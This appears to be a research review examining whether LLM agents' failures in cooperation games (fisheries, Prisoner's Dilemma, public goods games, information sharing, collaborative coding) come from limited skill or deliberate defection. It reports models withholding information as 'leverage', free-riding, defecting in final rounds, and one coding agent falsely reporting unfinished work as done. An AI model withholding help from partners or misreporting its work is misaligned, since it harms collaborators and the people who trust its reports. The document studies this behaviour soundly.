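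Without the workflow or any discussion, OpenAI's o1 reached this peaceful outcome in all ten trials, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus reached it twice each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. With four rounds of discussion, the last three models each reached it in four to six trials out of ten. The log of a failed trial would show a country starting a conflict, although the agent playing it may simply not have looked far enough ahead.

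The same kind of calculation has the opposite effect in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is mutual defection. After four rounds of discussion, both Claude models avoided mutual defection in every trial, and GPT-4o did so in nine of ten. Hua and colleagues consider this less rational, because the models trusted each other without good reason. They designed the workflow to lead agents back to the equilibrium and report that it made agents more rational and harder to exploit.

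A tool that finds equilibria can prevent conflict in one game and cause it in another. It can also change the goals an agent acts on, because it recommends what a self-interested player would do. An agent that defects after using the tool may only be following that recommendation.

### Do longer records help?

If agents fail to cooperate because they forget, a fuller record should help. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models in four repeated games of up to 500 rounds, varying the number of past rounds included in the prompt from zero to 80.

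A short record of past rounds usually helped cooperation, but longer records lowered it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 47.4% of the time with no record, 99.1% with a record of one round, and 20.6% with a record of 80.

One possible explanation is that the model loses track of a long record, which would be a capability failure. Liu and colleagues tested this in the Trust Game by keeping the record at 80 rounds but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models, so the agents were largely reacting to what the record contained, and its length alone wasn't the main problem.

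This still doesn't show whether the agents reacted sensibly. An agent that can see dozens of defections has some reason to distrust its partner, and the invented record hides that reason. But the agents may also have kept distrusting their partner after it was ready to cooperate again. When Liu and colleagues paired agents that saw 80 rounds with agents that saw two, the ones with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the Trust Game.

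A long record also preserves the harness's mistakes. If the harness logs an unreadable reply as a defection, an agent that sees only the last two rounds will no longer see that entry two rounds later, but an agent that sees the last 80 can keep holding it against its partner.

Records of moves are different from ledgers of promises. In Diplomacy, France's ledger might include the entry "You promised to support Germany's attack on Belgium this turn." If only France can see it, the ledger mainly helps France remember. If Germany can see it too, breaking the promise may hurt France more in later turns, so France might keep it even if forgetting was never the problem. An experiment on forgetting should therefore keep each agent's ledger private. GPT-5.2 departed from announcements that its prompt had just repeated, so even a private reminder may not be enough.

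### Writing the strategy once

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) removed the need for a model to remember and reply in every round. They asked GPT-4o to describe a complete strategy for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma and then rewrite it in Python. The code played the game, which ruled out forgetting the last move or producing an unreadable reply. Many of the programs could detect simple patterns in an opponent's play.

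Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every style of prompt. With the basic prompt, two cooperative strategies earned 3.00 points a round each, the full reward for mutual cooperation, while two aggressive ones earned 1.81. Forgetting during play can't explain this difference, which came from the strategies themselves, so written code is a useful way to study disposition. Neutral strategies did almost exactly as well as cooperative ones, which Willis and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o leans towards cooperation.

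Some of the aggressive strategies' poor results seem to have come from bad design. In another condition, GPT-4o criticised each strategy and rewrote it before turning it into code. Aggressive strategies then cooperated more, and their earnings rose from 1.81 to 2.20 against each other and from 2.09 to 2.57 against cooperative strategies. The criticism may have shown that constant defection earns little, or the request for it may have led the model to interpret "aggressive" more mildly.

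Writing a strategy as code moves the chance of error to an earlier stage. If GPT-4o mistranslates "forgive after one round" as "never forgive", the program repeats the mistake throughout the game, but an experimenter can find the error by reading the program before the game starts. Code can't show whether an agent that plans to keep its word would break it when it sees a tempting opportunity during play, because the program is already finished.

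### How to separate calculation from advice

The sentence that named the sustainable catch in GovSim could have worked as a calculation, a moral cue or an instruction. A better tool would show what follows from several choices without recommending any. For one fisherman at a full lake with four others, it could display:

| Your request (tons) | Request of each other agent | Your catch this month | Lake next month |
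|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 60 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 at most | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 20 on average | 0 |

The table includes the tempting choices and the cases where restraint is useless. It also does not predict how the other agents will behave. A forecast that showed only equal catches would encourage the agent to assume that everyone will behave alike.

A number can still act as a hint. The experimenter could test for this by replacing the table with the true statement that a total catch of 30 tons leaves the lake full next month. A total catch of 50 tons also leaves it full, because the lake can't hold more than 100 tons. An agent that uses the statement as information can still work out that ten tons each is sustainable, while one that settles on six tons each is probably treating the 30 tons as a target.

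Any tool also makes the agent stop and read before it acts, which may help in itself. To test this, a control group could get an irrelevant tool, such as one that converts tons to kilograms, with replies as long as the forecasting tool's. If the irrelevant tool improves cooperation as much as the forecast does, the forecast's content wasn't what helped. Liu and colleagues applied a similar principle when they used invented records to keep the prompt the same length.

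The experimenter can also give the tool to agents told to care only about their own income. This test works only where a selfish agent that understands the game would still defect. In the ordinary fishery, a good forecast might lead a selfish agent to catch less in order to protect its later income. A month that all the agents know is the last would be a better test. If the forecast still reduces an agent's catch in that month, the agent is probably treating the forecast as advice.

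### When the tool makes no difference

When a tool fails to restore cooperation, the agents may not have wanted to cooperate, or they may have used the tool wrongly or not at all. *ASTRA*'s solver, for example, takes what the partner values as an input. The model has to infer this, and if it guesses wrong, the solver gives an exact answer to the wrong problem. Kwon and colleagues ran the solver many times with slightly different settings, partly to reduce this risk.

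The experimenter can narrow down why an agent overfished by checking the logs to see whether it called the tool, entered the right numbers and repeated the answer correctly. Overfishing is better evidence of deliberate defection if the agent did all this than if it never opened the tool. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can mention a fact without acting on it. In *The Memory Curse*, some models mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their written reasoning and still cooperated most of the time.

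The experiment may also be too small to show whether memory helps. *DPBench* (2026) tests agents that compete for shared resources and can deadlock, meaning that none of them can proceed. Five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of runs without memory, 85% with a record of the last three steps, and 90% with a record of the last five. Adding a round of communication to the three-step record lowered the rate to 80%. Each memory condition had only 20 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the 80% result was 58% to 92%, so the paper doesn't claim that memory can't help.

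Another option is to let software carry out the agent's choice, much as Yadav and colleagues did when they automated one side of an exchange. In the fishery, each agent could choose between "keep the lake full" and "catch as much as possible this month", and a program would work out the catch. If the agents choose the first option and the lake survives, their earlier overfishing probably came from trouble working out how much to catch. If they choose the second, poor arithmetic is no longer a good explanation, though they might still be acting out of distrust. The labels may push a model towards the answer that sounds better, so the experimenter should also try neutral descriptions of the same two options.

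## Can the agents reach the good outcome when they are told to?

When agents overfish or fail to reach a deal, an experimenter can compare their result with the instructed-cooperation ceiling, the best result they get when told to pursue the group's interest.

Suppose five agents in the fishery each catch 40 tons a year with neutral instructions, and 100 tons when the prompt tells them to maximise the group's total catch. A program that makes no mistakes catches 120 tons per agent, which is the perfect-play ceiling. With neutral instructions, each agent falls 80 tons short of that ceiling, and the instruction to maximise the total catch recovers 60 of those tons.

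The model and the harness are the same in both cases, so poor arithmetic or a faulty parser is a weak explanation for the 60 tons. Selfishness is a better explanation, but the agents may also have misread the neutral prompt as a request to catch as much as possible, and the instruction would correct that too.

The last 20 tons are harder to explain. The agents may have miscalculated, ignored the instruction, or overfished because they doubted that the others had received it. So failure under instruction doesn't prove that the agents were unable to do better. Comparing them with perfect play doesn't identify the cause either, because the perfect-play result depends only on the game and the program.

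Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, tested models in negotiation role-plays where each side had a fallback if the talks failed. Without an explicit instruction to cooperate, the models' success rate was 50–80% lower than with one, and 50–60% lower than that of people in earlier studies. If 80 of 100 instructed negotiations succeeded, a relative drop of 50–80% would leave between 16 and 40 successes.

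The models could evidently reach deals, so a general inability to negotiate doesn't explain most of the failures. A lack of goodwill probably isn't the whole explanation either, since giving the agents agreeable personalities had only a marginal effect. The instruction may have helped mainly by making clear that the aim was to reach a deal. It may also have led some agents to accept bad terms, which would look like an improvement if success were measured only by whether they agreed.

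### Ten agents that can help for free

In their experiment on free help, Yadav and colleagues told every agent from the start to cooperate, so even the baseline results show how the models did under that instruction.

Each of the ten agents began with ten of the 100 pieces of information. An agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. For each finished task it submitted, the agent earned $10,000 and received a new task. A public directory showed who held which pieces. Agents could send as many requests and replies as they liked in each of the 20 rounds.

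The programmed policy requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task. Requesting takes one round and submitting happens in the next, so each agent finishes two tasks every two rounds:

10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 / 2) = 200 tasks

The measured average was 204, because pieces spread over time and some tasks need fewer requests later on.

A score of 204 represents a group that answers every request without error. An unusually generous group could beat it, though none of the eight models did. If all ten agents sent all their pieces to everyone in the first round, each could submit two tasks in each of the 19 later rounds, for a total of 10 × 2 × 19 = 380, the most the rules allow.

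Yadav and colleagues ran each model five times in each condition. The last two columns come from the conditions in which software took over one side of the exchange. A response rate above 100% means agents also sent pieces nobody had asked for.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of perfect play | Requests answered | Share of perfect play, requests automated | Share of perfect play, replies automated |
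|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
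| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini stayed below 20% of perfect play when software did the asking, but all three exceeded 90% when software did the answering. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models could do the work but withheld information. In their summary for general readers, they write that many of the eight models "refused" to help.

The condition with automated replies shows that a model can ask for pieces and submit tasks. It doesn't show that the model can read many requests, find the right pieces and send them to the right agents, because software does all of that. So the experiment never tests the ability to answer separately from the willingness to answer.

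### Was o3-mini unwilling or overloaded?

The result for o3-mini is especially puzzling. It answered nearly every request when the agents wrote the requests themselves. Having software write them should have helped or made little difference, but output fell by two-thirds.

| o3-mini | Agents write requests | Software writes requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 102.8 | about 35 |
| Messages per completed task | 4.4 | 23.3 |
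| Requests answered | 94.6% | 76.5% |
| Completable tasks submitted | 95.4% | 60.7% |

A fixed unwillingness to share can't explain this drop, though it could explain a low score in both conditions. Automation may have made the agents less willing, for example because the automatic requests offered no favour in return. It may also have given them more requests than they could handle.

Multiplying messages per task by the number of tasks gives roughly 450 messages per run without automation and 820 with it, or about two and four messages per agent per round. Messages per task were five times as high with automation mostly because there were fewer tasks to divide by. Four messages per round isn't obviously too much for a language model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1% of perfect play with the same kind of automatic requests.

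But the same arithmetic is evidence against unwillingness. Given the response rates, o3-mini sent about 350 replies per run with automation and 220 without it. It sent more information while the group completed far fewer tasks. These estimates are rough because they combine averages and the 23.3 figure has a margin of error of 11.1.

Some of the lost output had nothing to do with sharing. With automated requests, o3-mini's agents submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they held every piece. Submitting a task earns money for both the agent and the group, so neither selfishness nor spite explains leaving one unsubmitted. If the agents had submitted all of these tasks, they would have completed about 58 (35 / 0.607), or 28% of perfect play, instead of 35.

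Small lapses in answering also add up, because a task needs four pieces. If an agent lacks all four and each request has a 76.5% chance of being answered, it gets everything on the first attempt only 34% of the time (0.765⁴). At 94.6%, it would do so 80% of the time. Agents then resend the unanswered requests, which leaves more to answer in the next round. A heavy load can therefore result from poor answering as well as cause it.

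Even the drop in the response rate is uncertain. Another table in the appendix reports the same 102.8 tasks for o3-mini but a response rate of 70.5% instead of 94.6%. If the lower figure is the right comparison, o3-mini's response rate didn't drop.

Yadav and colleagues also ran the game with 20 agents and interpret the results as a sign that agents struggle to process requests in a larger group. For o3-mini, the reported share of completable tasks submitted falls from 95.4% with ten agents to 46.8% with 20. But the 46.8% is the 187 tasks it completed divided by 400. The same calculation for ten agents gives 51.4%, not 95.4%, so the real decline is small. For every model and for the programmed policy, the reported response rate with 20 agents is 85% of the rate with ten. Independent measurements would be unlikely to match so exactly, so these figures are poor evidence of overload.

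Overload and unwillingness are therefore both possible but unproven. An experiment could help distinguish them by having software submit the finished tasks as well and giving each agent a short list of the requests it hasn't answered. If o3-mini still left requests unanswered, unwillingness would be a much better explanation.

### What do the private notes add?

To support their conclusion, Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 private notes from 45 runs for phrases about withholding, leverage and putting one's own tasks first. They counted phrases such as "wait for" separately, because an agent that writes them may just be waiting for a reply.

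The stricter search matched 39.3% of o3's notes, as mentioned earlier, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's and only 0.1% of o3-mini's. So o3-mini, one of the three models classified as unwilling, hardly ever wrote about withholding anything. Its notes may also come from different runs, since it completed only 27.2 tasks per run in this analysis.

For o3, the notes are stronger evidence. Its roughly 1,000 notes contain 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". They also contain about 27 market-related terms per 1,000 words, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A word search will catch some innocent uses of "leverage", but probably not enough to explain a difference this large.

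Yadav and colleagues describe the notes as reasoning that agents produce before choosing their actions, but the required reply format lists the actions first and the note afterwards. This adds to the usual doubt about stated reasoning, because a note may be explaining moves that the model has already written down.

#### Did o3 know that help was free?

The notes may also show a misunderstanding. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". But senders keep their copies, so it would have lost nothing by sending first.

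The prompt printed in the appendix never says that agents keep the information they send. It tells them to use the send command to "transfer" information, which could easily suggest giving it away. An attentive agent could work out the rule by noticing that pieces remain in its inventory after it sends them. But an agent that missed this would have a reason to hold on to pieces it needed, even if it cared about the group.

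In the note about a "bargaining chip", o3 also mentions that the piece has a value of 100. That number is only the piece's content, and every task pays the same whatever the numbers are. The agent may have mistaken the number for a price.

The prompt also included a board showing every agent's revenue and a statement that agents could alter the information they sent, which would halve the recipient's payment. These features might lead a model to treat the other agents as rivals despite the instruction.

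o3 may still have withheld information deliberately. It wrote about leverage far more than other models did with the same prompt, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. But withholding a piece to gain an advantage is different from guarding it because the agent thinks sharing it means losing it. A comprehension question such as "If you send the Q4 sales data to agent 3, can you still use it yourself?" could help distinguish the two.

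### Which remedies helped?

Yadav and colleagues tested three changes. The first paid the sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of what a task earned. The second added the three-line protocol to the prompt. The third hid the revenue board, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows the change in completed tasks, and its last column shows how close each model came to perfect play with the protocol.

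| Model | Payment | Protocol | Hidden information | Share of perfect play with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +190.7% | +82.6% | +22.1% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | +74.5% | +99.3% | +48.8% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +46.8% | +78.0% | +26.2% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +20.3% | +64.4% | +113.6% | 10% |
| o3-mini | +19.6% | +25.3% | +29.4% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +9.6% | +20.6% | +3.5% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.1% | +2.4% | +0.5% | 81% |
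| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.7% | +5.9% | −15.0% | 69% |

The payment helped o3 most, which fits with o3 being unwilling to share for free. But o3's response rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of completable tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%. The payment wasn't for submitting tasks, so it seems to have changed more than o3's willingness to share. With the payment, even a selfish agent had a reason to answer every request, yet o3 reached only 49% of perfect play.

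For o3-mini, hiding information was the most effective of the three changes and the payment was the least. Yadav and colleagues suggest that smaller models improved because they no longer compared their earnings with those of others. But hiding information also shortens the prompt, so the models could have improved because they had less to read. This second explanation would fit GPT-4.1-mini particularly well, since that model also did badly when software answered all its requests.

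### Failures when nobody can gain

Sharing in this game didn't change the sender's earnings, but each agent still had its own earnings. In other experiments, the agents share a single result, so an agent that spoils it also harms itself.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents solve a maze. Each agent could see about half the squares, and both had to agree on every move. To find out where failures came from, they also tested each model alone, once with the full map and once with the two partial maps. A model that fails with the full map can't solve mazes. One that fails only with the partial maps has trouble combining them. If a model succeeds alone in both cases but fails with a copy of itself, the problem lies in working together.

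Almost all of the 32 models did worse in pairs. In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) were the same either way, so the agents didn't notice the mismatch at first. In the log, they could appear to be stubbornly contradicting each other about where the walls were.

The first message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates and asking for the missing squares, while GPT-4.1-mini explained only its symbols. When a stronger model wrote the opening messages before a weaker one took over, much of the gap closed. o3 had looked very uncooperative in the game of free help, but it could evidently share information well when both agents had the same maze to solve.

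Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*) improved results on the same maze task by correcting how agents reported their confidence. Suppose Alice's evidence gives action A a 70% chance of being right. Bob has evidence that lowers this to 55%, and Alice has another clue that would then lower it to 45%, making action B more likely to be right. If they tell each other only which action they prefer, Bob says "A" and Alice can't tell that he has doubts. She therefore can't interpret her second clue, and they choose A. Both reason perfectly and want the same thing, but they can't tell each other how confident they are.

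Asking the models for probabilities often didn't help on its own, because the probabilities were unreliable. When the researchers adjusted them to match how often such reports had proved right, performance improved consistently across the tested models. The agents' goal didn't change, so at least this part of the shortfall was a capability failure.

#### Two programmers and one codebase

In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents each add a feature to the same software. They work on separate copies and can send each other messages, and they succeed only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that wrote both features.

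Letting the agents message each other reduced editing conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to agents that ignored what their partner had told them, 32% to agents that did not do what they had promised, and 26% to poor communication.

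One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported the work as finished, but the merged code didn't contain the check. In Diplomacy, a player who did this would look like a traitor. Here the agent had nothing to gain from breaking its promise, because the attempt failed for both agents. Agents can therefore build up a record of broken promises without any conflict of interest.

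In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if every agent's feature has to work. If each feature independently had the same chance of success as in the two-agent groups, the rate would fall to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, so larger groups probably found it harder to coordinate.

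These tasks all divide information between agents, so a single agent with all the information is often a more useful comparison than a programmed policy. It shows whether the model can solve the problem when no information has to be shared. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses this comparison as the upper bound for groups that have to pool facts before making a decision.

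### When the instruction contains the solution

The instruction "Maximise the group's revenue" gives an agent only a goal, while "Request what you need, answer every request and submit at once" also gives it the method. DeepSeek-R1 reached 46% of perfect play with the goal alone and 82% with the method, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The higher score alone would make DeepSeek-R1 look highly capable, but it may have needed the researchers to do the planning. A calculation aid that recommends a move creates the same problem.

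The method can also change how an agent interprets its task, as it may have for GPT-5-mini. An improvement could therefore come from a better plan, a clearer understanding of the task, or following a more specific instruction.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested a more general instruction in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also turn a light on or off without losing points, but the two haven't agreed on what the light means.

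The prompt told the agents to do well with partners they had never met. Agents running on different models still scored well below 5 on average, because Alice often chose the light. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Each treated its own reading as the natural one. Bob could easily conclude that Alice had lied to him, although the two shared every point.

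Hayler and colleagues then added an instruction to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. With this instruction, the agents consistently paid to reveal the animal and earned 5 points. The instruction has no reference to cats, dogs or lights, but it rules out the tempting mistake and leaves the safe choice. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence that they could have found the solution from the goal alone.

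In games where agents could have worked out a shared code as they played, however, the same instruction made them keep choosing the safe option. An experimenter who used it there would set the instructed-cooperation ceiling too low.

Even accurate information can make agents do worse. GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75% of the time as Alice, but only about 5% of the time when it was told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy. It seems to have wrongly trusted the copy to read the light the same way. Newer models don't reliably avoid the problem. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 revealed the animal more often when they reasoned longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

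Strategic advice can backfire too. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and share one score of up to 25. According to *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), a prompt that gave strategic advice and encouraged the models to reason about probabilities raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 4.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.9. The same prompt lowered the scores of every model without built-in reasoning except Mistral Medium 3.

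An experimenter who tries only one instruction can therefore underestimate what a group can do. Experimenters should try several, first giving only the goal, then adding that every agent has received the same instruction, and finally adding the method. If the fishery recovers once the agents know that the others have the same instruction, distrust was probably the main obstacle. If it recovers only when the prompt tells each agent to catch ten tons, the agents can follow the solution but may not have been able to find it.

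## Which failures look like deliberate defection?

In several experiments, models described the payoffs correctly, worked out that the selfish move would earn them more, and chose it. A misread rule or an arithmetic error is unlikely to explain that choice. The strongest evidence for deliberate defection comes from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They should make fewer mistakes than other models, yet in some games they cooperate less.

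### Reasoning models that free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pool. The harness multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among the group's members. Members of one group can then spend tokens from a second allowance of 20 to reward or punish each other. Each token spent adds one token to another member's earnings or removes three. The agents can't talk, and they get new labels every round so they can't recognise one another.

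If all seven agents join the same group, each token returns only 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so an agent loses about 15.4 tokens by giving all 20. But if everyone gives everything, each earns 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody gives anything.

| Model | Tokens given (of 20) | Decisions to give five or fewer | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
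| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The top four are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. The researchers ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, and the others five times.

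The results for o1-mini are the best evidence of deliberate free-riding. One of its agents gave ten tokens in the first round and lost about 11 overall because others punished it. It then moved to the group without punishments and gave nothing. It explained that others had been giving about ten tokens and that it could earn more by keeping its own, which correctly describes the incentives in that group.

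The researchers don't describe a comprehension check, and the prompt never stated a goal. It included the rules, a request for the best strategy and each agent's earnings rank. In Andreoni's experiment, showing people their rank cut their contributions roughly in half. o1-mini may have taken the goal to be earning as much as possible, or more than the others. Giving nothing is the right choice for either goal in a group of seven without punishments.

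o1-mini may not have played the whole game well, however. It earned less than any of the ordinary models and slightly less than the 40 tokens that a group of complete free-riders would earn. In the other group, giving nothing could attract punishment, and six punishment tokens would cost an agent 18, more than the 15.4 it saved. When GPT-4o classified the agents' explanations for their choice of group, it identified a wish to avoid complexity in 27.3% of those from defecting agents, compared with 0.4% of those from agents that became more cooperative. So o1-mini may have left the group where cooperation could be profitable partly because that group was harder to reason about.

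The other reasoning models behaved differently. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly gave about ten tokens whatever happened, which looks more like a habit of choosing the midpoint than a calculation. At high effort it gave more but earned only 37 tokens a round. A group's earnings can fall below 40 only if its members punish each other, since each punishment destroys four tokens in total. An agent trying to maximise its own earnings or help the group would want to avoid this.

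### When defection is the right answer

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites these results and similar ones by Li and Shirado (2025) as evidence that training models to reason makes them less cooperative. But in its own experiments with six newer models, all six defected throughout in games played only once, regardless of their size or whether they used reasoning.

The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. The best reply to $5 is therefore $4, the best reply to $4 is $3, and the best reply to $3 is $2. Reaching $2 takes several steps of reasoning, so a player that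 reasoned poorly would be more likely to stop at a higher price, and its capability failure would tend to look like cooperation.

Tewolde and colleagues say their agents were instructed to pursue selfish goals, which made defection the correct answer in all four games. The result shows that the models could find that answer, but it is weak evidence of how they would act if they could choose their own goals.

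#### Making cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

- *Repetition:* after each round, the same players continue with probability δ. Suppose one of them cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Always cooperating with this player earns 2/(1 − δ) on average, while defecting from the start earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more.
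- *Reputation:* players get new partners each round and can see how those partners behaved before. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners behaved.
- *Mediation:* players can let a mediator with a public rule choose for them. For example, it might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. Using this mediator never earns a player less than choosing for itself.
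- *Contracts:* players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a player that defects against a cooperator has to pay it 1.5 points, both end with 1.5. Cooperating then earns 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector.

Contracts and mediation worked best among capable models. Repetition also produced cooperation, but much less when partners kept changing. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the models that earned the most became more common. This raised cooperation further under the mechanisms, and the Gemini 3 models did best overall.

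These changes test comprehension through behaviour. If the models had defected out of habit, or because a parser misread their replies, contracts would probably not have helped much. Most of the agents' explanations also referred at least partly to self-interest. The models were therefore probably responding to the payoffs when they defected in the original games.

By the same reasoning, any defection that remains under the mechanisms looks more like a mistake. An agent that defects under the contract above earns less than it could have, whatever its partner does. With reputation, the cause is harder to identify, because the agent may have misread a long history or have good reason to distrust its partner. Cooperation under a contract is also weak evidence of kindness, since a selfish agent would cooperate too.

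### Similar skill, different cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Their scores were similar in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the models are about equally skilled, a difference this large would seem to come from disposition.

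The contrast doesn't depend on the two extremes. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, but about 0.5 for the published cooperation rates.

But similar scores are informative only if the tests are sound. In one of the five games of strategic depth, two players each request $11 to $20. As the study describes it, both get their money if the total is $20 or less, and otherwise the lower request wins. The total is always at least $22, so each player should undercut the other until both ask for $11. The study gives $15 as the equilibrium, so a model that played perfectly could appear to have made a mistake.

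The cooperation rates aren't fully comparable either. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other and a set of programmed strategies, five times per pairing. Nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the programmed strategies, once each. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate among the sixteen, at 56.8%, so a wide gap remains.

#### Who defects in the last round?

The models' responses to their partners and to the end of the game are more informative than their overall rates. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds.

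| Model | Cooperation, all rounds | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in round 9 and in none in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Arithmetic errors or unreadable replies wouldn't all fall in the last round. To do this, the model had to track the round number and understand why it mattered. This is among the clearest evidence of deliberate defection in any of these experiments, although the model broke no promise and the prompt didn't ask the players to help each other.

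GPT-5 Nano defected far more often, but its motive is less clear. When players know which round is last, the textbook solution is to defect from the start, and GPT-5 Nano mentioned "equilibrium" in its explanations three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did. It may have applied that solution every time. Against a partner playing tit for tat, as in the earlier example, always defecting earns less than half the available points. GPT-5 Nano didn't know its partner's strategy, but a skilled selfish player might have tried cooperating to find out.

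Claude Opus 4.6 usually copied its partner's last move and kept doing so in the final round. The study suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but also notes that the model may just not have reasoned backwards from the final round. The study doesn't describe a comprehension check. Asking the model "Can your partner respond to what you do in this round?" would help distinguish these explanations.

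Llama 3.3 70B's results suggest that these rates are not fixed traits. It cooperated only 19.9% of the time here, and did so more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, however, it gave more than any other model.

### Agents that vote down their own rescue

Rehm studied agents that found a way to save their group and then rejected it. In his version of the fishery, called GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents each need seven tons of fish a round. An agent that catches less must make up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good.

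After each harvest, the agents can propose laws as short Python programs. A law might limit catches, move savings between agents or permanently remove a member. The harness runs each proposal on a copy of the game, shows the voters a summary and the immediate effects, and enacts the law if a majority approves. The law then runs again every round.

When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls from 100 tons to 56. A full lake then supports a catch of 28 tons, enough for four agents but not five. Without savings from earlier rounds, an agent has to leave or starve. Only 2.5% of groups with lawmaking avoided starvation in this version, and no groups without lawmaking did.

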